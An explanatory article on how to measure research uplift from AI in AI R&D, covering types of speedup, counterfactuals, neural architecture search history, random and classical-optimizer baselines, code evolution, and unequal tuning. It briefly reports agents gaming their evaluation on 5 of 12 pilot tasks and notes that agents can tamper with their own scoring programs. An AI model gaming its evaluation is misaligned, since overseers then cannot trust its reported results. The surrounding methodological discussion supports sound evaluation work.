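# Measuring How Much Automated AI Research Speeds Up AI Progress

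## What research uplift is and who relies on the number

Research uplift is the factor by which help from AI raises research output, compared with what the same people would produce with the same resources but without that help. The number gets the most attention in AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, because a better system can help build the next one, so a large uplift might lead to further uplift. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of company researchers, officials and academics, finds that the leading AI companies already use their own models in their research. The participants disagreed about how much this speeds up the work and whether the work will keep accelerating or level off.

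A typical piece of evidence is that an AI agent (a model that works on a task over many steps, writing code, running it and reading the results) finds a change to a training program that makes a language model train 1.3 times faster. One such task is the NanoGPT speedrun, which *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses as a test. The aim is to train a tiny language model on eight processors to a fixed prediction error on unseen web text, as fast as possible. *A-Train* (2026) describes a single coding agent that redesigns both the learning algorithm and the systems code underneath it. What can we infer from a factor of 1.3 about the speed of AI research?

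The 1.3 describes a training program, which is a piece of research output. To get a speed from it, one also has to know how long the agent took, how long a person would have needed to find something as good, and whether the change still helps when the model is large. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the rules by which the maker of the Claude models manages catastrophic risks, gives an illustration in which algorithms become three times more efficient in a year. At that pace, a gain of 1.3 amounts to a little under three months of progress. Even if the agent needed only one day, this would not show that it works nearly ninety times faster than the field, because the yearly tripling is what remains after people have thrown out the changes that fail at scale or duplicate one another, and the agent's change has not yet gone through that.

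### Three kinds of speedup

Using one word for three different ratios causes much confusion. A *task speedup* is the time a task takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's useful output across all parts of the job. *Progress acceleration* is the rate at which AI capabilities improve now, divided by the rate in an earlier period.

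*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt by the research group Epoch AI to list the tasks in AI R&D, has more than sixty tasks in six categories, including writing experiment code and monitoring training runs. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold researcher uplift to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a larger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get less than ten times as much done per hour as one.

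Progress acceleration is also easy to miscalculate, because AI capabilities grow by multiplication. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, so the gain is 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

A small example shows how much the ratios can differ. A researcher works forty hours a week and spends four of them writing scripts that plot results. An agent cuts the four hours to twenty-four minutes, a task speedup of 10. The week's work now takes 36.4 hours, so the researcher's uplift is 40 divided by 36.4, or 1.10. Suppose every colleague gains as much. They still need experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas, and the agent doesn't add any. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR writing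 in his own name, cites a rough formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research varies as labor to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 1.10 makes algorithmic research 1.05 times as fast. Larger training runs account for the other half of Anthropic's ninefold gain that year, and the agent doesn't affect them. The year's gain therefore rises from 9 to about 9.5, and the progress acceleration is 1.03.

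The result is small because plotting was a tenth of the job. The same steps give large numbers when AI helps with most of the work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates a researcher uplift of about 2.8 and an overall research speedup of about 1.8 from this figure, assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that a line of code is still as valuable as it was. He thinks 2.5 is a better central guess for the uplift, since AI may write longer code for the same job. Cotra starts from the overall speedup instead, and estimates that AI might have to speed up researchers about tenfold to double overall progress and keep it doubled while ideas become harder to find.

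The plotting example also ignored changes in what the researcher does. When AI makes one kind of work faster, people do more of it, so the measured speedup depends on which set of tasks one times. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) describes an engineer who writes documents and pull requests (packaged changes to shared code). Before AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five; with AI, each takes one hour. The engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between the two, and the value of the day is the square root of the product of the two counts. The engineer therefore produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day before AI, and 4 of each with AI.

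- The old day's work, done with AI, would take 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.67.
- The new day's work, done without AI, would have taken 24 hours, an uplift of 3.
- The value of the day has risen by a factor of 2.24.

The value figure is the one that corresponds to researcher uplift. It lies between the other two figures when people spend their time where it is worth most and correctly judge how much AI helps them, but neither condition can be assumed. Once agents can finish in an afternoon a software project that used to take weeks, people also start projects that would not have been worth the effort before, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". The task speedup on such a project may be enormous while the gain in value is close to zero.

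### The counterfactual

Task speedup and researcher uplift both compare work done with AI to a counterfactual, a case that did not happen, in which the same people do the same work without AI. Progress acceleration compares two real periods, so in principle anyone with the data can observe it. But attributing the acceleration to AI also requires a counterfactual, which is how fast progress would have been without AI.

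Nobody can observe how the same research would have gone without AI, because each piece of research happens only once. A researcher who has solved a problem with an agent cannot solve it fresh, and no company has an identical counterpart that worked without AI. Experimenters instead estimate the difference by assigning AI at random across many tasks and comparing averages. However, METR (2026) found in February that a growing number of software developers refuse to take part because they do not want to work without AI.

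Without an experiment, one can still estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI had language models make this estimate for the code that engineers added to one repository. It noted that engineers without AI would have built less, or built something else, rather than producing the same code more slowly, so the estimate is an upper bound on the time saved. It corresponds to the figure of 3 in METR's example, where the value had gone up by 2.24.

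Keeping "all else equal" is also difficult because AI help may lead a company to buy more compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when researchers get more done, their company has a strong incentive to buy them more experiment compute, since their ideas would otherwise have to wait to be tested. Uplift as defined above holds compute fixed and credits AI with the rest of the speedup. Another approach is to compare progress with what would have happened if the company had never had the AI. In that case it might not have bought the extra compute either, so AI would get credit for some of the speedup from that compute too. Both approaches are reasonable, but they give different answers, so a published figure is hard to interpret unless its authors state which one they used.

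### Who uses the number

Several groups have to act on these estimates regardless. Anthropic's policy recommends much stronger safeguards once AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress, which a footnote distinguishes from doubling researchers' productivity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics partly for companies with such safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Outside evaluators check the companies' figures. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Forecasters use uplift to estimate when AI might fully automate AI research, though Epoch AI complains that they mostly extend trends in whatever is easy to measure. Governments need the numbers to decide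 what companies must report and whether to require a minimum level of human involvement, but they have little information. Toner and colleagues observed in January 2026 that the first transparency laws for advanced AI did not focus on R&D automation, which left officials dependent on what companies volunteered. Anthropic has since volunteered more in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including an estimate of how much of its AI R&D is performed by AI.

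### Automated machine learning and neural architecture search

People claimed that software could do a machine learning researcher's work before language-model agents existed. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software chooses models, settings or training procedures in place of a person. Its best-known branch, neural architecture search (NAS), looks for a neural network's structure, which includes the number and type of layers and how they connect. NAS became one of the most popular topics in the field in the late 2010s, and other researchers then re-ran enough of the work to show which claims held up.

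Elsken, Metzen and Hutter's survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides the field into three parts. The *search space* is the set of networks that the method may choose from, and people usually design it. One popular space contains more than 10<sup>18</sup> networks. The *search strategy* decides which candidate to try next. *Performance estimation* is the evaluation of candidates. The straightforward way is to train each network fully and score it, but that takes so much computing that most methods use a shortcut. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (2023), gives the example of extrapolating from the early part of a training run.

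An agent that does research on training has the same three parts. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that try to improve the training of a small language model. People set up the search space and the evaluation by supplying the code and limiting each experiment to five minutes on one processor. The agents chose the changes, with one team working on the network's structure, another on the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network at each step) and another on the training schedule. The score was bits-per-byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode a byte of text it has not trained on. Five-minute runs are a shortcut like those used in NAS, and a change that helps in the first five minutes may not help over weeks. The teams reached a score of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. This comparison does not show how many experiments a person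 would have needed.

Both fields share some vocabulary. A *hyperparameter* is a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network. A *seed* is the number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting values, so identical code gives slightly different results with different seeds. Researchers train on one part of their data, use a *validation set* to choose among candidates, and keep a *test set* aside to score the one they chose. If they choose by test score instead, the score they report will be too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

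NAS researchers got these things wrong often enough that two of them wrote a guide. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, declined to name flawed papers and invited readers to open any five recent ones, where they would very likely find most of the mistakes. Four failures matter for uplift:

- Weak baselines. Many papers never compared their method with random search, which draws candidates at random and keeps the best. In uplift terms, they set the counterfactual too low.
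- Unequal tuning. Authors trained their new network with a better recipe than its rivals had received, so that all else was not equal.
- Benchmark overfitting. A method that sees the test too often learns the test, and its score overstates what it can do elsewhere.
- Irreproducibility. Without the code, others could rarely repeat a result, and even with it Lindauer and Hutter sometimes needed several runs to get the published number.

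The comparison between NAS and agents is limited because their search spaces differ. A NAS method could return only networks that its designers had allowed for, and in a well-designed space almost any network was good, so much of the credit belonged to the designers. An agent with write access to a code base is not restricted to a fixed set of options. The agent in *A-Train* could change the learning algorithm and the systems code together, and an agent with more freedom can replace its original question with a better one. Evidence from NAS may therefore understate what agents contribute. The same freedom can let an agent tamper with the program that scores it, which a NAS method choosing from a fixed list of layers could not do. It also makes it harder to compare an agent with chance. The simplest check for NAS researchers was to test a network drawn at random from the space, but a random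 edit to a training program will usually just break it, so anyone making the comparison for an agent must first decide what to use as a random baseline.

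## Weak baselines: comparing automated search with chance

When an automated search finds a better network than people had been using, the search method may be good, or anyone who tried that many candidates might have found one equally good. Comparing the method with random search over the same search space, with the same scoring, helps to distinguish these explanations, because the method contributes only what it gains beyond chance. Early researchers in neural architecture search (NAS) seldom made this comparison properly.

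### Random search and the first NAS methods

Neural architecture search (NAS) became popular after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google presented work in 2017 that used reinforcement learning to train one neural network to propose the structure of others. Methods of that generation trained every candidate in full, and one search could take thousands of processor-days. Two methods from 2018, ENAS and DARTS, cut this to a few days on a GPU. Their developers reported only very small random baselines. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) counted one random network for ENAS and 8 or 24 for DARTS, depending on the benchmark. Two other groups had run longer random searches but trained every candidate in full, although earlier work had shown that random search is far faster if it drops weak candidates early.

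Li and Talwalkar tested two versions of random search on the search spaces that the DARTS team had designed, using a computing budget similar to that of DARTS.

Random search with early stopping trains each random network for one epoch, or one pass through the data. The best quarter then get four times as much training, the best quarter of those get four times as much again, and so on up to 300 epochs, so bad networks use very little of the budget.

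Random search with weight sharing takes even less compute. All the candidate networks are built from the same parts, so the program keeps one set of weights for each part. For each small batch of training data, it draws a random network and updates only the weights that network uses. It then scores thousands of random networks with the shared weights, without training them individually, and trains the best one from scratch. ENAS and DARTS also share weights, but ENAS chooses networks by reinforcement learning and DARTS by gradient descent, while this method samples them at random.

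The two benchmarks were Penn Treebank (PTB), a text dataset scored by perplexity, and CIFAR-10, a set of small images scored by the percentage of wrong labels. Lower scores are better on both.

| Method | PTB perplexity | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89 (best run) |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76 |
| Random search by the DARTS team (8 or 24 networks) | 59.4 | 3.29 |
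| Random search with early stopping (over 300 or 700 networks) | 56.4 | 3.03 (best run 2.85) |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 |

DARTS beat random search on PTB by 3.7 perplexity points when random search tried eight networks, but by only 0.7 when it tried a few hundred. The lead disappeared when random search used weight sharing. ENAS had no clear lead over random search. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce its PTB result from the published code, and the DARTS paper had reported a worse perplexity of 58.6 using that code. On CIFAR-10, DARTS stayed slightly ahead of random search.

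Li and Talwalkar also repeated their own searches, with worse results. A second run with weight sharing on PTB scored 56.5, and six runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92. These results make random search competitive with DARTS, but not better. On PTB, all of these methods did worse than a hand-designed network that scored 54.4, partly because it had an output layer that the searched networks lacked.

### Why chance does so well

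A random draw from these search spaces is unlikely to produce a bad network, because experts had made many of the design choices before any search began. On PTB, the search covers only the small repeating unit of a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time. The unit has eight nodes, each of which takes the output of one earlier node and applies one of four standard functions to it. This allows about 2.6 billion different units, but people had already chosen the size of the surrounding network and how to train it. On CIFAR-10, the available parts were standard filters and pooling steps from hand-designed networks, and the final network stacked twenty copies of the units that the search produced.

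Even with billions of candidates, random search's chance of finding a good network depends on the share of good candidates, not the size of the space. One draw has a 1% chance of landing in the best 1%, eight draws have about an 8% chance, and 300 draws have about a 95% chance. If the networks in the best 1% all perform about equally well, a cleverer method can't improve much on 300 random draws, although the good networks must still be identifiable after only a little training. Comparing a new method with only one or eight random networks will therefore nearly always make it look better than it is.

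Li and Talwalkar suggested reporting a "multiple of random search", which is how many times more compute random search would need to get an equally good result. This is a speedup in the same sense as in the previous section, with random search as the counterfactual.

In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, Biderman and Scheirer (2020) describe a 2019 study in which Saining Xie and colleagues wired image-recognition networks with standard random-graph generators from social network analysis. The group chose generators that nobody had used for NAS, to minimize the influence of its own ideas about what makes a good network. Some of the random networks matched the state of the art, a null result for search. Yet Biderman and Scheirer found that, of the 144 papers that had cited the study, more than three quarters cited it as an example of NAS being effective, and more than a quarter called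 it a state-of-the-art method.

Biderman and Scheirer conclude that NAS "by and large does not work". This is a stronger claim than Li and Talwalkar's results support, because DARTS kept a small lead on one of two benchmarks. Those results do support the narrower claim that most of the improvement papers credited to search methods came from the search space and from ways of scoring many candidates with little compute.

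### Code evolution against plain sampling

The question came up again once language models could write the candidates. In *code evolution*, a language model rewrites programs, a script runs and scores them, and some of the better or more unusual ones go back into the prompt for the next round. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improved several mathematical bounds this way in 2025. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system of the same kind.

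Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, observed that developers rarely compared code evolution systems with anything simple, and proposed two baselines. Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did part of the work there as an intern, so they had no obvious motive to make Sakana's ShinkaEvolve look bad.

- *Independent sampling* sends a language model the same prompt over and over, up to 2,000 times in the mathematical tests, runs every program that comes back and keeps the best.
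- *Sequential conditioned sampling* asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without an error, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. It starts afresh after ten rounds and does this six times. High-scoring programs have no better chance of getting into the prompt than low-scoring ones.

Gideoni and colleagues tested the baselines on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied on two, while sequential sampling beat it on four and tied on two. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs at once.

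Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a lucky or unlucky run could change these counts. They adjusted its settings in its favour because it was not competitive with its defaults. The $20 budget was also far too small to show what a long run of any of the methods could do. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 592 to 593, while both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Gideoni and colleagues expect similar results at larger budgets. They point to later work on proving theorems, in which a very simple pipeline kept up with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

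How well a system performs can depend on what people put into its setup. One of the nine problems is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for this problem contains expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in three out of three runs with this prompt, but in only one out of three with a minimal prompt that contained almost no such knowledge. Three runs per prompt are too few to measure the size of the effect, but a comparison in which only one system gets the hints is clearly unfair. Both baselines did worse with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than with the minimal one, perhaps because the standard prompt was written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

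How a problem was formulated mattered more than the search. In the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, the best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all stopped at 0.3521. They were all choosing coefficients for a function made of four polynomial terms. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With another $20, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482. This reformulation, which people came up with, improved the bound by about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had. The NAS gains had likewise depended on search spaces designed by experts.

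Code evolution can also design agent scaffolds, programs that call a language model several times and combine its answers. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an older system called ADAS to design scaffolds for questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each search kept the scaffold with the highest score on the 2024 questions, a score that was partly luck. On the 2025 questions, the accuracy of the chosen scaffolds fell by more than 10%. A simple majority vote, which asks the model five or ten times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5% and beat them all. When the researchers tested each scaffold ten times instead of three, the 2024 scores of the searched scaffolds fell as well. ShinkaEvolve's apparent difference from independent sampling also vanished, and it had a 49% chance of winning a single comparison. Better testing helped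 more than a better search did, as independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a ten-way vote when the top candidates were retested with more repetitions.

Two further tests gave similar results. The first used ten machine learning competitions, with 24 hours for each. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six of them, but independent sampling matched or beat it in only two. For the competitions, both baselines needed an extra step in which the model repairs its program until it runs. The second test used ten hard optimization tasks, with 50 programs each, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

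### Agents against classical optimizers

The baselines discussed so far either use no intelligence or use a language model. Classical hyperparameter optimizers, which researchers have used for over a decade, fall between the two. A common one, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), sorts past trials into good and bad, estimates which settings are typical of the good ones, and tries more of those.

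*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and classical algorithms on autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The language-model training task in *AutoScientists* also came from autoresearch. Every method got 24 hours on one GPU, in five-minute training runs, and three attempts with different seeds. The classical methods could change 14 settings that a script had extracted from the code. Some of the language models were limited to the same settings, while others could rewrite the code freely.

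| Method | What it could change | Bits-per-byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | nothing | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, an open model | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | any code | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Classical optimizer combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

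Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models do not beat the best classical methods. Claude Opus 4.6 effectively tied with them, since results vary by about 0.002 between seeds. Still, a strong model that was free to change anything did no better than a 2011 algorithm tuning 14 settings, even though the comparison did not count the time the model took to think. Qwen did worse than random search when it had to pick settings, because it kept making small changes in one narrow region. It did much better when it could edit code, but classical methods reached the same level about four times faster.

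The best result came from a hybrid of a classical optimizer, CMA-ES, and a language model. CMA-ES proposes every trial, and on 30% of them the language model receives the optimizer's internal state and may override the proposal. These overrides can draw on knowledge that is unavailable to an optimizer given only scores. In one case, the model switched the network to an attention pattern that takes less compute and rounded the batch sizes to powers of two, which suit the hardware.

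This was a single task, and the models had no tools and could not look up papers. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found the opposite in a small test, where a language model beat TPE when both tuned the same settings on one configuration. The language model reached 0.9780 bits-per-byte at its tenth trial, while TPE's best in 30 trials was 0.9808 (lower is better).

Agents have a much larger advantage over classical optimizers when improving a model takes more than better settings. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, and at least one agent succeeded on every benchmark. To see how much of the improvement came from tuning, they reran Claude Opus 4.6 on six benchmarks with the same budget, but only let it run classical optimizers over the existing settings. Tuning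 recovered about half of the original gain on two benchmarks and less on the others. On a benchmark for detecting features on Mars, tuning improved the score by 4.3%, compared with 46.4% for the unrestricted agent, which had replaced the main part of the network. On an electrical power flow benchmark, tuning gained 4.6%, compared with 64.4% for the unrestricted agent, which had found a better training objective. The agent found that objective in only two of four runs, but the other two still gained about 30%.

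*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapted autoresearch to nine other goals, such as making the model smaller or using less memory, while keeping its predictions almost as good. Each method had 100 experiments per goal. In the comparison using Claude Opus 5, TPE came last on all nine goals. It cut the model from 50 million parameters to 26 million, while the best agent reached 13 million. It cut peak memory from 44 gigabytes to 6, while the best agent needed less than 0.4. TPE could not change the program's structure, and structural changes help with these goals.

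The studies differ in the goal and the strength of the model, so we can't tell from them how much of the agents' improvement since Ferreira and colleagues' test is due to better models. But in each study, the search space was decisive. A classical optimizer is hard to beat when 14 settings contain most of the available improvement, but when they don't, an agent can search beyond the settings people chose.

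There is also some evidence that agents can do the job of the experts who designed the NAS search spaces. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026, not the NAS researcher) analysed two agents that were building a detector of car collisions in dashcam videos. After 50 experiments the agents' best average precision was 0.985, against 0.965 for random search over the full space. But random draws from the candidates the agents had proposed did slightly better, at 0.988. Apparently the agents helped by proposing good candidates, and the order in which they tried them added nothing. These figures may be unreliable, because Li was testing Li's own software and the paper elsewhere gives 0.9245 as the best score, which is hard to reconcile with 0.985.

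### Is the pipeline better, or does AI help?

A discovery is real even if a simple method can make it. A better bound is still an improvement, and a smaller model still saves memory. Gideoni and colleagues accept this and say only that a discovery does not prove the merit of the method behind it. The same applies to the more practical results, which are just as useful whichever of the competing agents had the ideas. When Chen and colleagues let an agent combine ideas from their searches and trained the resulting model for an hour instead of ten minutes, it scored 0.9112 bits-per-byte, against 0.9295 for the original program at the same size.

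The simple baselines rely on Gemini 2.5 Pro for every program, so they are also not evidence against AI. On four of the nine mathematical problems, sequential sampling beat the best bound known before AlphaEvolve, at $20 per problem. The model's training data ended months before AlphaEvolve appeared, so it had not memorised the answers. This suggests that a language model can improve on known bounds without a complicated pipeline. The results do not show whether a mathematician with an ordinary numerical optimizer could have done the same in an afternoon.

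A baseline that keeps the language model but removes the pipeline tests whether the pipeline is better. Finding out whether AI helps requires a baseline without the language model.

The evidence on pipelines is mixed. Chen and colleagues included a plain loop that keeps one program, tries one change at a time and adopts it if it helps. The loop came second overall with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several far more elaborate systems. *AutoScientists* is the best argument for more elaborate pipelines, because its teams needed about half as many experiments as a single agent. Their first improvement was to change the order of two steps inside the network, which the single agent had never proposed in 100 attempts. But the system's advantage seems to depend on the model it uses. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it came first with Claude Opus 5 but fifth of six with GPT-6 Astra, where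 it used only 30 of its 100 experiments on average.

Comparing a system's best run with a baseline can also exaggerate the difference. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes five runs of a multi-agent system with GPT-5.2 and identical inputs. The best run reached 0.964 bits per byte, against 1.020 for a simple greedy loop, while the worst only matched the loop. The average lead was 0.026, less than half the best run's lead of 0.056.

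### A ladder of baselines

Anyone who claims that AI speeds up research can compare the AI's result with increasingly demanding baselines. Each baseline should have the same goal, data and scoring as the AI, and any baseline that involves search should also have the same compute.

1. **No search.** This is the program or model as it stood before. If there isn't one, a trivial predictor will do, such as one that always gives the commonest answer. Beating it shows only that something improved.
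2. **Random search.** This shows how much comes from trying many candidates in a good space. Since random edits to code mostly break it, the practical version draws random values for the settings, as Ferreira and colleagues did. Even then, 56% of their random trials ran out of memory.
3. **A classical optimizer.** This shows whether the task needs more than tuning. A tie here is damaging to a claim of uplift, because people could have run the optimizer without any AI.
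4. **Plain sampling from the same language model.** This shows what the pipeline adds. A tie here does no damage to a claim of uplift, since the AI has still done the work. It only moves the credit from the pipeline to the model.
5. **A person with equal resources.** The person has the same compute and may use classical optimizers and published papers, but no language model. This is the only baseline that resembles the counterfactual in the definition of uplift.

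The choice of baseline can determine whether automated search appears to help. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the starting program by 0.014 bits per byte and on random search by 0.010, but did not improve on TPE. Nobody did the task by hand, so the experiment gives no uplift figure.

Strong baselines used to take researchers a lot of time to build, which is one reason they left them out. AI has made them much quicker to build. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from studies in leading scientific journals, each of which had introduced a new deep learning model. They asked Claude Opus 5 to write a reasonable baseline for each task, as a script that could run for at most 30 minutes without a GPU. They then measured how much of the performance gap between a trivial predictor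 and the published model each baseline closed. The median was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the baseline equalled or beat the published model. The instructions included the published score for most tasks, which may have helped Claude a little, but it never saw the test answers.

The comparison with a person is still expensive, and none of the experiments with agents in this section includes it. Zhong and colleagues call its absence the main gap in their own evaluation. "Equal resources" also needs a careful definition. If an agent uses eight GPUs for 12 hours, the person needs the same 96 GPU-hours, but probably more than 12 hours of calendar time to think about what to run on them. The agent's resources should include the cost of running the language model and the hours people spent preparing the task. Zhong and colleagues had to rebuild every benchmark by hand before an agent could start,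 and in a pilot without that preparation, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks.

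## Unequal tuning: when the new method gets more effort than the old one

Even the right baseline can lose unfairly if nobody tuned it enough. People who invent a training method often spend weeks tuning it but take the old method's settings from an earlier paper. Their comparison then reflects the difference in tuning effort as well as the difference between the methods.

Suppose a new optimizer trains a language model to a target loss (a measure of its prediction errors) with 100 units of compute. The old optimizer needs 140 units with settings copied from elsewhere, so the new one looks 1.4 times as fast. When someone tunes the old optimizer as carefully as the new one, it needs only 110 units, so the new optimizer is 1.1 times as fast. The rest of the apparent speedup, a factor of 140/110 or about 1.27, came from tuning, and users of the old optimizer could have had it without switching.

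Small tuning mistakes can produce factors of this size because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, cite estimates that language modelling loss falls with compute to the power of about 0.05. At that rate, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute. A learning rate that leaves the old optimizer's loss 2% too high would therefore produce the whole factor of 1.4 in the example.

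### The training recipe in neural architecture search

Published NAS methods often differed in three ways at once: how they searched, which networks they could choose from, and how they trained the final network. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, devised a measure that isolates the search. They drew eight random networks from a method's own search space and trained them with the method's own recipe. They also ran the method's search eight times and trained the networks it found in the same way. The relative improvement compares the two average accuracies:

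100 × (method − random) / random

If a method's networks average 97.5% and random networks average 97.0%, the relative improvement is 0.52%. This test is easier to pass than the random search in the previous section, because the baseline is the average random network rather than the best one.

Yang and colleagues tested eight methods, including DARTS and ENAS, on five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the method did worse than the random average. The results ranged from −3.44 for ENAS to 2.87 for StacNAS, both on CIFAR-100. Only PDARTS scored above zero on all five datasets, and its best result was 1.20.

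Yang and colleagues mostly kept the settings the developers had chosen for CIFAR-10, so some of the methods may have done badly because they needed more tuning. They argue that either a method should work on a new dataset without retuning, or the retuning should count as part of its search. None of the eight methods' developers had reported how long tuning took.

Yang and colleagues found that the training recipe mattered more than the network. They took eight random networks from the DARTS search space and trained them with recipes of increasing complexity. The simplest recipe was just 600 epochs of training. The most elaborate used 1,500 epochs, a wider network and several tricks, such as blanking out patches of the training images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by more than 3 percentage points between these two recipes, while the largest gain of any search method over random networks on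 that dataset was 0.69 points. With the best recipe, one random network reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time. A team with a better recipe than its rivals could therefore come close to a record even if its search contributed nothing.

### Old methods that caught up

Researchers in other fields have also gone back and tuned the old methods properly. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) did this for the LSTM, a 1997 network design that newer language models had supposedly overtaken. After about 1,500 rounds of automatic tuning on the Penn Treebank text dataset, the LSTM did better than the newer designs.

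Metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, had a similar correction. Papers in the field often claimed more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. In 2020, Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim tuned old and new methods the same way and found the real gains were marginal.

### The winner can depend on the tuning budget

Even when two methods are tuned equally, the one that scores higher after five trials may not still be ahead after fifty. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed reporting the score a method can be expected to reach after *n* trials, for every *n* up to the number actually run.

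The calculation assumes that each trial draws its settings at random. Let *F*(*v*) be the probability that a single trial scores *v* or less. The best of *n* trials scores *v* or less only if all *n* do, which has probability *F*(*v*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The probability that the best score is exactly *v* is therefore *F*(*v*)<sup>*n*</sup> − *F*(*u*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *u* is the next lower possible score. The expected best score is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability of being the best.

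Which of two methods scores higher can depend on how many settings are tried. Suppose method A scores 70 with any settings, while method B scores 80 with one setting in ten and 60 with the rest. The chance that *n* trials of B all miss the good settings is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, so its expected best score is 80 − 20 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 62 after one trial, 69.4 after six, 70.4 after seven and 77.6 after twenty. B is therefore the better choice only for someone who can run at least seven trials.

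Dodge and colleagues found cases where the better method depended on the tuning budget. They gave two text classifiers 50 random tuning trials each on sentences from film reviews. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and a neural network did better beyond that. They also checked a published finding that leaving a pretrained part of a language model fixed works better than continuing to adjust it. The finding held for tuning budgets between about six hours and a day but reversed with ten days of tuning.

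The same curves can show how much tuning went into an old result. For a 2018 paper that compared four models, Dodge and colleagues estimated how many random trials each model would need to match its published score. The simplest baseline needed about 2, and the paper's own new model needed about 20. All four models improved substantially with a larger tuning budget. Readers usually can't check this themselves, because only 10% of the fifty papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 conference gave the number of tuning trials.

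*F* is unknown, so Dodge and colleagues estimate it from the trials they have. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the resulting estimate of the expected best score is too low on average. The estimate treats the *n* trials as draws with replacement from the recorded scores, so the same score can come up twice while the best one is left out. With 25 recorded scores and *n* = 25, the draws miss the best score 36% of the time. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations with 25 trials, the error was large enough to put the wrong model ahead for budgets of 20 or more trials. Their corrected formula averages the best score over all sets of *n* different trials.

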